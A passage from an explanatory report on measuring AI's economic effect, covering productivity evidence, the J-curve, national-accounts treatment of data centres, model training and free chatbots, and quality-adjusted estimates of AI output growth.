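The timing is good evidence that AI didn't start the acceleration, but weaker evidence about what has kept it going. Syverson thinks AI may be contributing by now, and that this becomes more plausible the longer the acceleration lasts. Jason Furman, an economist and former White House adviser, estimates that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, or less than a tenth of a point a year (interview with 冯, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, 2026).

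### The case for a visible effect

The best-known argument that AI already shows up in the data comes from the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson. In February 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 (Fortune, 2026). Output had kept growing, so each worker must have produced more than economists had thought. Brynjolfsson calculated that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and concluded that the United States was entering a "harvest phase" after years of investing in AI. He has a $400 bet with the economist Robert Gordon on how fast productivity will grow this decade, and The Decoder notes that he also co-founded an AI consulting firm.

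Official figures published afterwards only partly support this argument. The Bureau did revise hours down and productivity up. But its figure for productivity growth in 2025, as reported by CME Group, was 2.2%, down from 3.0% in 2024, even though the gains from AI were supposed to begin that year.

Brynjolfsson's method also gives the same result whether AI or something else makes output grow faster than employment. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, a reprint from The Economist, notes that tighter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction, where productivity is relatively low. If 90 workers each produce $100 an hour and ten each produce $40, the average is $94. If five of those ten leave, the average rises by 3%, to about $96.80, although none of the remaining workers produces more.

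Comparing industries is a better method because economy-wide changes affect the result less. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis compared the time workers in each industry said AI saved them with how far that industry's productivity growth had risen above its pre-pandemic trend. For each extra percentage point of time saved, growth was 2.7 points faster on average, with a correlation of 0.32, according to a summary by Vistage.

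A correlation of 0.32 means time savings account for only about a tenth of the variation between industries. The 2.7 is too large to be the direct effect of the time saved, because if workers save 1% of their hours and spend all of that time producing more, output per hour should rise by about 1%. Either AI helps in ways the survey missed, or industries whose productivity growth was already speeding up for other reasons also adopted more AI.

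Other comparisons give similar results but don't establish much more. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that productivity grew faster in industries with more AI adoption, but that adoption explains little about which industries drove the national pickup. Syverson also found a positive relationship, but it was too weak to rule out chance. The relationship is more than twice as strong without retail, where productivity accelerated despite little use of AI, but Syverson warns against excluding retail just because it doesn't fit. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* reports that AI raises productivity in its main model, but the results are less robust when AI is assumed to have become widespread at a different time.

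The most suggestive evidence comes from the information sector, which includes software publishers. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity there has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. AI's effect should appear early in this sector, because more than 35% of its firms used AI in late 2025, compared with 10% to 15% in manufacturing and retail. Even a large gain there could be hard to see in national statistics, because a sector with 2% of all hours worked would add only 0.2 percentage points to national productivity growth if its own productivity grew ten points faster.

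In their Federal Reserve paper, Carollo and colleagues look at when productivity picked up and how intensively firms use AI, while Brynjolfsson infers AI's effect from growth that employment does not explain. The industry comparisons are stronger evidence of a visible effect than Brynjolfsson's calculation, but they are compatible with Carollo and colleagues' conclusion that the national effect is small.

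### How large an effect to look for

A rough calculation gives the size of the effect that economists are trying to detect:

productivity gain ≈ share of workers using AI × share of their hours saved × share of saved time turned into output

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025), AI users reported saving 5.4% of their work hours in the previous week. About 28% of workers in the 2024 surveys used generative AI at work. If all the saved time became output, productivity would rise by 0.28 × 5.4% = 1.5%. Bick and colleagues estimate 1.1%, which matches this calculation if a little under three quarters of the saved time becomes output.

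The table repeats the calculation for late 2026, about four years after ChatGPT appeared. The 40% and the middle figure for hours saved come from surveys, but the other inputs are illustrative.

| Case | Workers using AI | Hours saved by users | Saved time turned into output | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 3% | 25% | 0.3% | under 0.1 points |
| Middle | 40% | 5.4% | 50% | 1.1% | 0.3 points |
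| High | 40% | 10% | 80% | 3.2% | 0.8 points |

The high case would explain the whole pickup since mid-2022, and the middle case a bit more than a third of it. Hours saved are self-reported, and the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. There is even less evidence on how much of the saved time becomes output. Someone who finishes a report early may start another or go home.

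Evidence from firms supports the lower half of the table. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years. They expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three, or a little under half a percentage point a year. Goldman Sachs found gains of about 30% in two uses of AI but none across the economy, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity at the economy-wide level'*. Both findings could be right, because a 30% gain in 1% of the economy's work would raise national productivity by only 0.3%.

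Revisions to the productivity statistics are as large as the effect of AI in the middle case. The Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of productivity growth for the year to the third quarter of 2026 by 0.3 points between the first release and the second. It also cut its estimate of annualised growth in the first quarter of 2026 from 0.8% to 0.3% (Quartz, 2026). In an earlier release, it reduced its count of hours worked for most of 2024 and 2025 without changing output, which raised average growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. Over six years, an extra 0.2 points a year adds up to about 1.2%, slightly more than the total gain from AI in the middle case.

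### Why TFP doesn't isolate AI

Total factor productivity removes the effect of giving workers more equipment. But because it is calculated as a remainder, it also includes changes in how fully firms use their capacity.

TFP rises when firms use their existing staff and equipment more fully. If a stronger economy brings a restaurant 10% more diners, and it serves them with the same cooks, waiters and kitchen, its output rises by 10% while its measured inputs stay the same, so its TFP also rises by 10%. When business is slow, many firms keep staff they don't fully need, and TFP falls. These swings largely cancel out over several decades but can be large over the four years since ChatGPT appeared.

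Mistakes in measuring inputs also cause errors in TFP. If labour receives 60% of income and statisticians overstate the growth of hours by one percentage point, they understate TFP growth by 0.6 points, twice the yearly gain from AI in the middle case.

Economists can therefore reach quite different conclusions from similar data. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told 冯 that higher TFP did not drive labour productivity growth in 2024 and 2025, and that TFP growth had turned negative in 2026. The official estimate is that TFP grew by 0.8% in 2025. Mihov's remark about 2026 appeared in July, after labour productivity had barely grown in the first quarter. In the third quarter it grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, but neither quarter's growth is a good guide to the effect of AI.

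### The productivity J-curve

The statistics could also understate AI's effect, because firms have to change how they work before they get much out of AI. Syverson describes how they train staff, redesign processes and restructure departments. These are investments, because they use resources now to raise output later. When a firm pays employees to put up an office building, the national accounts count the building as output, but when it pays them to redesign the organisation, the accounts usually count their hours and not the improved organisation.

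A hypothetical firm has 100 workers and a fixed amount of equipment. In the first period, each worker makes one unit of goods. In the second, ten workers reorganise the firm around AI instead of making goods. In the third, all 100 make goods again, and the better organisation raises output to 110 units. Four of the ten extra units are an ordinary return on the investment in reorganisation, like the return on a new machine.

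| Period | Goods produced | Output including reorganisation | Measured TFP | True TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before AI | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2. Reorganisation | 90 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| 3. Afterwards | 110 | 110 | 110 | 106 |

Measured TFP first falls by 10%, although true TFP stays the same, because statisticians miss some of the firm's output. In the third period, measured TFP rises by 22%, while true TFP rises by 6%. Statisticians now miss one of the firm's inputs, the improved organisation, and attribute its contribution to TFP. A graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs above where it started, roughly in the shape of a J.

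Measured growth is too low only while uncounted investment, such as time spent on reorganisation, is rising as a share of output. If firms devote a steady 1% of output to reorganisation, measured output is always about 1% too low, but its growth rate is right. To hide half a percentage point of growth a year for four years, that share would have to rise by about two percentage points, equivalent to moving one worker in fifty into full-time reorganisation. That could happen, but a good survey should be able to detect it.

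In the J-curve, measured productivity growth overstates true growth during Brynjolfsson's "harvest phase", so a figure of 2.7% would exaggerate the improvement even if AI caused all of the increase. The national figure also averages firms at different points on the curve, as Furman's description suggests. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI and have become less productive as a result, most have not seriously started, and perhaps 10% have made large gains.

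### Telling a J-curve from a small effect

Slow growth in measured productivity would not prove that AI has no effect, as Syverson rightly concludes. In work on earlier technologies, Syverson, Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock found that productivity could be understated for well over a decade, with a cumulative error of 10% or more. However, a theory that allows a dip of unknown depth and length is compatible with almost any productivity figure for the next ten years, so evidence of AI's effect has to come from something other than national productivity numbers.

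Researchers could follow individual firms to test whether AI's effect follows a J-curve or is simply small. If it follows a J-curve, firms that adopt AI should spend many hours on training and redesign, fall behind similar firms in productivity at first, and later overtake them. If the effect is small, adopters should stay roughly level with similar firms throughout. The comparison would have to account for younger and more productive firms adopting AI more often.

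Firms report larger productivity gains from AI than the changes in revenue and employment they credit to it would imply, according to a column published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute. The column attributes the gap to delays and to quality improvements that haven't yet raised revenue, but executives overestimating AI's benefits would also explain it. If delay is the cause, the firms' revenue should catch up within a few years.

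St. Louis Fed researchers found that firms which speak positively about AI on earnings calls have also increased research and capital spending, according to Fortune (2026). This is evidence that firms are serious about AI, but the national accounts already count most research and equipment as investment. The J-curve depends on spending that the accounts don't count as investment, such as staff training.

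### Solow's paradox

Robert Solow, whose method the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses to measure TFP, wrote in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US labour productivity growth picked up in 1995, averaging nearly 3% a year until 2004, then slowed to about half that rate in the 2010s.

Supporters of the J-curve see the computer as a precedent for AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* applied Solow's paradox to AI before ChatGPT existed. It pointed out that AI's error rate in labelling photographs had fallen from over 30% in 2010 to under 5% in 2016, while productivity grew slowly. Productivity growth didn't pick up until 2022 at the earliest, and AI probably didn't start the pickup.

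The precedent shows that an important technology can take decades to affect national productivity. That doesn't mean AI will eventually affect it, because technologies that never had much effect would have looked the same in their early years. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) cautions that productivity growth stayed modest even as smartphones, cloud computing and earlier forms of machine learning matured.

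Baily and colleagues also distinguish inventions by how long their effects last. The light bulb made work safer and easier, but it stopped adding to growth once every workplace had one. The electric dynamo had a longer effect because factories first replaced their steam-driven belts and later rearranged production around electric motors. The microscope improved research, which led to further inventions. Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, but that such important technologies have taken a long time to spread through the economy in the past.

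If AI affects growth as the computer did, growth will probably be faster for about a decade and then slow down. Syverson calculates that growth of 2.2% a year instead of 1.5% would leave GDP per person 7% higher after ten years. Forecasts of explosive growth depend on AI doing something the computer didn't, such as automating most of the remaining human tasks or continually speeding up research. The computer boom offers little evidence about whether AI will do this.

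## What does GDP record when AI is built, sold and used?

GDP can rise because AI makes other industries more productive, but also because companies build data centres, train models and sell AI services. How much it rises depends on how statisticians classify each purchase. Measured by spending on final goods and services,

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

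Countries follow a shared rulebook, the System of National Accounts. The UN Economic and Social Council's resolution *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025) describes the latest revision as an update for developments such as globalisation and digitalisation. Adoption takes time, and Britain still calculates GDP by the 2008 edition, which counts software and research as assets but doesn't mention AI, according to the ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*. The US accounts have no line for AI, as *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* points out, so economists have to infer its contribution from broader categories.

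### A data centre filled with imported chips

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), estimates that a rack of servers with 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install. The rack accounts for about $3 million, and the building, power supply, cooling and other infrastructure account for the rest. If the rack is imported and American firms produce everything else, investment rises by $4.5 million and imports by $3 million, so US GDP rises by $1.5 million.

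Buying the rack doesn't reduce American production, though news reports often call imports a "drag" on growth. Subtracting imports only removes the $3 million that the investment figure includes but that was produced abroad.

Part of the rack's price also goes to American chip designers such as Nvidia, whose chips are mostly made in Asia. If $1 million of the $3 million pays for American design and statisticians record it as an export, GDP rises by $2.5 million instead. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the accounts may leave out some of this income.

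*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates the effect of the whole buildout. US spending on data centres and the equipment inside them has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending went on imports (nearly 90% for computers but only 10% for construction). That leaves a quarter of the 1.3%, or about 0.3% of GDP, for American producers.

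Furman then put the extra spending into FRB/US, a model of the US economy that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting. In the model, some of the extra demand spreads to other industries, but the Federal Reserve raises interest rates, which holds back housing and other investment. The total effect is again about 0.3% of GDP. Adding the boom in AI companies' share prices, which encourages people to spend more, brings it to about 0.6%. The rise in share prices is not itself part of GDP because it is not production.

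Neither figure includes any productivity gain from AI. Both come from a single model, which Furman warns in *What If?* tends to show small responses to changes. If the import share were 60%, American producers would receive 0.5% of GDP instead of 0.3%, although Furman thinks the trade data point to a share above 75%.

Much larger estimates circulated in 2025. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported Furman's calculation that GDP would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of that year without investment in information-processing equipment and software. This investment was 4% of GDP but accounted for 92% of its growth. Furman cautioned that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have produced about half as much growth elsewhere (Fortune, 2025). His calculation also didn't subtract imports.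 Carpinelli and colleagues, who did subtract them, attribute about 20% of growth in the first nine months of 2025 to technology investment.

AI investment's contribution to GDP growth also changes a lot from quarter to quarter. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports estimates by Federal Reserve economists that AI investment added 0.75 percentage points to annualised growth in late 2025 before imports were subtracted, but only 0.14 points afterwards. In the next quarter, it added 0.73 points after imports were subtracted.

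Building data centres adds to growth only while spending on them keeps rising. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) suggests the boom could require investment of 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032. If spending reached that share and stayed there, GDP would be higher than without the boom, but construction would no longer make it grow faster.

Running the rack can add more to GDP than installing it did. Carpinelli and colleagues found that such a rack rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year and costs about $0.2 million a year to operate. If a foreign company rents it for $6.6 million a year, US exports and GDP are that much higher each year, whereas installing it added $1.5 million once. But GDP is gross, so it doesn't subtract wear and obsolescence. If the $3 million rack lasts three years, the country uses up $1 million of it each year, and GDP overstates the gain by that much.

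### Training a model

Suppose an American laboratory spends $100 million on training a model: $60 million on cloud computing, $30 million on salaries and $10 million on data, all paid to American workers and suppliers. Statisticians treat this as research and development, which counts as investment, so GDP rises by $100 million. If the laboratory's accounts list the cloud bill as an ordinary business expense, statisticians may count it as an intermediate input, and GDP would then rise by only $40 million.

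GDP doesn't measure how good an AI model is. When a company makes an asset for its own use, statisticians value the asset at what it cost to make, as the IMF's *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts* explains. A failed $100 million training run therefore adds as much to investment as a $100 million run that produces the best model in the world.

Better algorithms can even reduce recorded investment. If algorithmic efficiency triples, the laboratory can train an equally good model with about a third of the computation. Effective compute stays the same, but the cloud bill falls from $60 million to $20 million, and nominal investment falls with it. Statisticians could see that the laboratory had produced as much as before only if they used a price index that adjusts for quality.

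The 2025 revision will make AI easier to find in the accounts. A late United Nations draft of its chapter on digitalisation classifies AI as a type of software and encourages countries to report it separately. It also treats data as an asset if companies use it in production for more than a year. Collecting training data could then count as investment, and GDP would rise when a country adopted the rule even if nobody collected more data. In *Digitaalista dataa tuotettiin koelaskelmien mukaan Suomessa 6,5 miljardilla eurolla vuonna 2023*, an article from Finland's statistical office, Tuomaala and Tåg estimate that digital data produced there in 2023 was worth about €6.5 billion, part of which will count as investment.

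AI companies now often replace their leading models within months, so the draft's recommendation to assume a long service life for software that learns from experience fits current AI poorly. The draft's rationale is that use can improve such software at no cost. Assuming too long a life wouldn't change GDP much, but it would overstate the country's stock of AI software.

### An AI service that a firm buys

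Suppose an accounting firm prepares $1 million worth of tax returns for households each year and buys nothing from other firms, so it contributes $1 million to GDP. It then starts paying an American AI company $100,000 a year. If it prepares the same returns at the same prices, its contribution falls to $900,000, the AI company and its suppliers contribute the other $100,000, and GDP stays the same.

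If the AI service lets the firm prepare 20% more returns at the same price, GDP rises by $200,000, twice what the firm pays for AI. If the AI company is foreign and the firm prepares no extra returns, GDP falls by $100,000, because part of the work now happens abroad. The AI company's revenue is $100,000 in all three cases, so it is a poor measure of the effect on GDP.

The length of a contract can also affect whether software counts as investment. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, an earlier draft of the same chapter, treats a software licence that lasts more than a year as an asset and a shorter one as usually an intermediate input. Two firms might each pay $1,200 for the same AI software, one for a two-year licence and the other month by month. The first purchase counts as investment and raises GDP directly, but the second doesn't. A shift from long licences to cloud services could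 therefore reduce software investment even while firms use more software.

Carpinelli and colleagues expect new data centres to add about as much to GDP each year through their services as building them cost. They assume that final users buy a large share of those services, because most firms outside the AI industry have only begun to use AI. But they know of no data on how sales divide between final users and businesses, and the United Nations draft describes cloud computing as mainly an intermediate input. As more firms adopt AI, more of the revenue from data centres will be a cost to other businesses, and this spending will raise GDP only if those businesses produce more with AI.

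### A free chatbot at home

*Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) cites figures from May 2025 that imply about 4% of ChatGPT's weekly users paid for the standard subscription. If a chatbot has 100 users and only four pay, at $20 a month each, household consumption rises by $80 a month. GDP has no separate entry for the 96 free users, however much they benefit.

The United Nations draft argues that this doesn't understate the company's total output, because the price of the paid version covers the cost of the free one. That is true if serving all 100 people costs $70. If it costs $100 and investors cover the loss, GDP still rises by only $80, so the accounts leave out even some of the cost of the service. If the free version improves so much that one subscriber stops paying, GDP falls by $20 a month although the users are better off.

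If advertising funded the free service, advertisers would pay the chatbot company and recover the cost through the prices of their own products. Household consumption would then show slightly more expensive shoes or insurance, but it still wouldn't include the chatbot service directly.

### A $500 service for $5

Suppose a household pays a lawyer $500 for a simple will. The next year, a similar household gets one from an AI service for $5. Nominal spending on wills falls by $495, and so does nominal GDP, unless the household spends the $495 on something else the economy produces, which the lawyer might now have time to help produce.

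The change in real output depends on whether statisticians treat the two wills as the same product. The table values both years' wills at first-year prices and assumes the AI service already cost $5 that year.

| Treatment of the AI will | First year | Second year | Change in real output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same product as the lawyer's will | $500 | $500 | none |
| The same product at half the quality | $500 | $250 | −50% |
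| A separate product | $500 | $5 | −99% |

Statisticians rarely make this choice for each product. They usually divide spending on legal services by a price index for legal services, and spending on software by a different one. If neither index compares the lawyer's price with the AI's, the result is close to the last row of the table.

Treating the two wills as the same product can also overstate the gain. Suppose ten more households that would not have paid a lawyer get AI wills. At the old price of $500 each, these wills add $5,000 to real output. But each household values its will at between $5 and $500, so the benefit could be anything from $50 to nearly $5,000.

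### Is there a large amount of "dark output"?

SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* argues that cases like this could eventually make most economic activity hard to measure. SemiAnalysis sells research to the AI industry and its investors, many of whom would welcome a finding that AI produces much more than official figures show. The article also promotes a paid service that tracks which tasks AI could take over.

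It distinguishes between work that AI takes over from people and work that nobody would have paid a person to do. For example, when the price of a literature review falls from $2,000 to $2, a researcher may order one before every project. For both kinds of work, the national accounts may record little more than the cost of the AI.

Legal advice has no standard unit, so statisticians estimate its quantity by dividing lawyers' receipts by a price index. If AI takes over the simplest documents, lawyers' receipts fall while the average price of their remaining work may rise. Statisticians would then record less output and higher inflation, even if people received as much legal help as before.

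But the article's main example is wrong for most businesses. It describes a firm that used to buy a $10,000 personnel service and now does the same work itself with $10 of AI, and it concludes that GDP falls by $9,990. The personnel service was an intermediate input. Suppose the firm sells $100,000 of furniture to households and has no other suppliers:

| Contribution to GDP | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
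| Furniture firm | $90,000 | $99,990 |
| Personnel company | $10,000 | $0 |
| AI company | $0 | $10 |
| Total | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The furniture firm gains the value added that the personnel company loses, so GDP doesn't change. If competition makes the furniture firm cut its prices, nominal GDP falls but real GDP doesn't, because statisticians can measure the price of a chair fairly well. Dark output from such replacements is therefore mainly a problem when households, governments or foreign customers bought the original service, or when the buyer's own product is also hard to measure.

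There is little evidence so far that dark output is large. SemiAnalysis identifies about $1.5 trillion of labour costs in tasks that AI could help with or take over, but describes this as "exposed labor, not missing output". It also finds that employment has fallen and wages have risen in exposed industries relative to other industries. Firms hiring fewer junior staff could produce this pattern whether or not any output goes unrecorded.

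For GDP to miss one percentage point of US growth because AI replaced paid services with nearly free ones, final spending on those services would have to fall by about $340 billion in a year, which would be hard to overlook. When AI does work that nobody previously paid for, no existing spending disappears, so measuring that work requires a different method.

### GDP-B and the value of free goods

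Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist Avinash Collis and three colleagues proposed a measure called GDP-B in 2019, in which B stands for benefits. They ask people to choose between keeping a free service and giving it up for a month in return for a payment. By varying the payment, they estimate how much each person would need to receive. To make people answer honestly, the researchers can carry out some of the choices with real money. They then add the growth in these benefits to GDP growth:

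GDP-B growth ≈ GDP growth + increase in the value of free goods / GDP

For Facebook, the addition was between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year.

In 2025, Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI had provided US consumers with $97 billion of benefits in 2024. Users wanted an average of about $98 to give it up for a month, and about 82 million American adults used it, so the yearly total is roughly $98 × 12 months × 82 million users. This equaled about 0.3% of GDP. If all of the benefit arrived in the two years after ChatGPT's release, it would have added about 0.17 percentage points a year to growth. Leading AI companies' US revenue from these tools was only about $7 billion.

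Such surveys have several weaknesses. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. They may also find it hard to imagine a month without a service. Adding up answers for different services can count the same benefit twice, because someone who loses only a chatbot can still use a search engine, but someone who loses both can't. In an earlier survey, the median answers for search engines, email and online maps added up to nearly $30,000 a year, more than many people earn.

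The result is also hard to compare with ordinary GDP. GDP counts tap water at its price, not at the amount people would have to be paid to live without it. Adding that larger benefit for free chatbots but not for cheap necessities makes chatbots look too important. GDP-B is more useful for measuring changes, since the benefit of tap water stays roughly constant from year to year.

Coyle and Poquiz list two other ways to value free services: the cost of providing them and the price of a paid version. For the 96 free users in the earlier example, with a cost of $1 per user, the three methods give very different monthly totals:

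| Method | Value of 96 people's free use |
|---|---|
| Cost of providing it | $96 |
| Price of the paid version | $1,920 |
| Average survey answer of $98 | $9,408 |

The middle figure is probably too high as a market value, because the free users chose not to pay $20. The cost could be far below the benefit. More accurate data wouldn't make these figures agree, because cost, price and benefit are different quantities.

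### Has digital technology hidden growth before?

Economists had a similar argument about the slowdown in US productivity growth after 2004. Some suspected that statistics were missing the benefits of smartphones, search engines and social media. David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf tested this in 2016. They found that official figures understated improvements in computer equipment, but that the error distorted productivity growth more before the slowdown, when more of the equipment was made in the United States. Correcting the error made the measured slowdown slightly larger. They judged the benefits of free services to be real but too small to make up for the slower growth.

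Chad Syverson reached a similar conclusion in 2017. The productivity slowdown had cost the United States about $3 trillion a year in output, far more than any reasonable estimate of the internet's unrecorded benefits. Productivity had also slowed in dozens of other countries, and the size of each country's slowdown was unrelated to how much digital technology it produced or used.

Households could still have gained a great deal. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, cites studies that found large benefits from online shopping and good home internet access. But unrecorded benefits can explain a slowdown only if they grow fast enough to make up for the missing growth, and the earlier digital benefits did not grow that fast.

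The same reasoning suggests that the benefit of free AI missing from GDP is too small to amount to an economic boom, since it is $97 billion in an economy of about $30 trillion. But it is about as large, relative to GDP, as Furman's estimate of the effect of building data centres, so leaving it out could seriously understate AI's own contribution.

The precedent may also become less useful as AI improves. Search engines and social media mostly gave people things they hadn't paid for before, whereas AI can also replace paid professional services, which GDP counts. Economists could adapt Syverson's test by checking whether household spending on services such as tutoring and legal advice falls fastest in the countries where people use AI most.

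## How fast does AI output grow once it is adjusted for quality?

In "Measuring the AI Economy", Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey estimate yearly growth of more than 2,000% in US output of AI. They adjusted spending on AI using price indexes that hold quality constant. Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who also works at the Anthropic Institute, and McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada.

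### From electricity to spending

Korinek and McKelvey estimated spending from projections of how much electricity AI data centres use. They used the power each type of chip draws and its share of the installed stock to work out how many hours the chips ran, then multiplied the hours for each type by its rental price. For example, if a chip and its cooling draw one kilowatt, a data centre that uses 100,000 kilowatt-hours has run its chips for a total of 100,000 hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that computing is worth $200,000.

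By this method, US spending on AI computing was $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Spending grew about 2.4-fold each year, while physical computing grew 3.1-fold. Korinek and McKelvey held the rental price of each chip type constant, so computing gets cheaper in their figures only when data centres install newer chips that do more work per dollar.

They also estimated spending from global chip sales, which gave growth of 291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025, compared with 145% and 142% for the United States. They consider the two methods consistent after allowing for geography, though the gap for 2024 is wide.

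Some of this computing goes to running finished models for users (inference), and the rest goes to training and research. Companies rarely disclose the split, so Korinek and McKelvey assumed it was even.

### Two deflators

For inference, Korinek and McKelvey used prices that Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues had collected for *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025) from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to AI models. They tracked the price of the cheapest model in each tier of benchmark scores and combined the tiers in a chained Fisher index. They added each new top tier to the index only in its second month, so that its launch price would not count as a price change. The price per token fell by about 97% a year, or 35-fold.

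But newer models also write longer answers, and buyers pay for every token. On benchmark questions, answers had been getting about 2.2 times longer each year. Suppose a million tokens cost $35 in the first year and are enough for 1,000 answers. A year later, a million tokens cost $1, but 1,000 answers take 2.2 million tokens and cost $2.20. The price of an answer has fallen by a factor of 35/2.2, or about 16, which is a fall of 94%. It follows that

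growth in inference output = 2.45 × 15.9 = 39-fold

where 2.45 is the growth in spending in 2024. If answers had lengthened fivefold a year instead, output would have grown only 17-fold.

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that training output grows 8.8-fold a year. They multiplied the growth in physical computing by the growth in algorithmic efficiency, which Ho and colleagues estimate at nearly threefold a year. Ho and colleagues' range for efficiency growth, 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold, would mean that training output grows between 5.6-fold and 20-fold a year.

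Inference output grew by 3,798% in 2024 and training output by 782%. The headline figure for that year, 2,290%, is the average of the two.

In their policy brief *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey call algorithmic progress the largest of three forces behind this growth, ahead of new data centres and better chips. For inference, however, they calculate its contribution as a remainder. Output grew 39-fold and physical computing 3.1-fold, so the remainder is a factor of 12.5, which also includes the effects of cheaper competitors and thinner profit margins. *The Price of Progress* estimates algorithmic progress at about threefold a year, excluding cheaper hardware and competition. With that figure in place of 12.5, inference output would have grown a little over 9-fold.

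### AI GDP

Korinek and McKelvey also propose a measure called AI GDP. They imagine that all data centres and AI laboratories are on an island, which imports electricity and labour from the human economy and sells AI services back to it. The island's GDP is everything it produces minus everything it imports.

In 2025, the island produced $110 billion of training, which counts as investment in new models, and $164 billion of AI services. Korinek and McKelvey did not observe the revenue from services, so they multiplied inference computing by 1.5 to allow for AI companies' margins. Free chatbot use therefore counts at the same rate as paid use. They then subtracted $12 billion for electricity, $11 billion for the engineers who build and run the services, and $0.4 billion for data centre staff. That leaves $251 billion, about the revenue of the US airline industry. Chips and buildings cancel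 out because the island imports everything it installs.

The $110 billion for training is gross investment, so it doesn't account for how quickly models lose value. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) followed models sold on OpenRouter and found that a frontier model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks. They estimate that net investment in individual models is between a seventh and a quarter of gross investment. If all the training spending had gone into individual models, net investment would be $16 billion to $27 billion. Some of the spending produces knowledge that developers carry into later models. This knowledge loses value more slowly, but no developer discloses how much it spends on it.

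### $251 billion or $31 trillion?

Real AI GDP grew about 27-fold in 2024 and again in 2025, or 744-fold over the two years. Korinek and McKelvey express it in 2023 dollars; the last row of this table shows the same index in 2025 dollars.

| AI GDP | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current dollars | $42 billion | $102 billion | $251 billion |
| 2023 dollars | $42 billion | $1.1 trillion | $31.2 trillion |
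| 2025 dollars | $0.34 billion | $9 billion | $251 billion |

At 2023 AI prices, AI output in 2025 was about as large as the US economy. At 2025 AI prices, it was less than 1% of the economy, and AI output in 2023 was no larger than a medium-sized company's.

Neither version of real AI GDP measures the size of the industry. The $31 trillion is what the AI used in 2025 would have cost at 2023 prices, but people would have bought far less at those prices. The current-dollar row is the one to compare with the rest of the economy.

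The choice of base year changes the dollar amounts but not the growth, which is 744-fold in both of the lower rows. Growth does depend on how much weight each kind of output gets. Between 2023 and 2025, inference output grew about 1,500-fold and training output 78-fold. Together they grew 790-fold when valued at 2023 prices, but only 149-fold at 2025 prices, because inference had become so cheap that each unit counted for much less relative to training.

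The headline 2,290% is an average that weights each activity by its share of spending in the first year. With the second year's shares, growth in 2024 would be about 1,340%. The Fisher index, which Korinek and McKelvey use for AI GDP but not for this figure, would give about 1,750%.

### Have AI prices really fallen by 94% a year?

Other economists have found much slower price falls. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared two methods using prices from January 2025 to July 2026. A matched-model index, which follows the price of each model from month to month, fell by 7% a year. Zhu also built a hedonic index, which uses benchmark scores to estimate how price varies with quality, then measures how the price of a given quality changes. It fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%.

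The table shows how much inference output would have grown if spending rose 2.45-fold and prices fell at each rate. The OECD figure is Zhu's conversion of an index that covers several kinds of AI model.

| Source | Period | Yearly fall in price | Growth in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | 2025 to mid-2026 | 7% | 2.6-fold |
| Zhu, hedonic | 2025 to mid-2026 | 40% | 4.1-fold |
| OECD | early 2023 to early 2025 | 58% | 5.9-fold |
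| Zhang and colleagues | 2024 to 2026 | 70% | 8.2-fold |
| Korinek and McKelvey | 2023 to 2025 | 94% | 39-fold |

Timing explains part of the gap. Zhu's hedonic index did not fall between January and July 2026, so the fastest declines may be over. Korinek and McKelvey also follow only the cheapest model in each tier, whereas Zhu averages over all the models on sale. Prices have fallen fastest at the cheap end of the market. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that token prices fell faster than Moore's law only among economy and mid-priced models.

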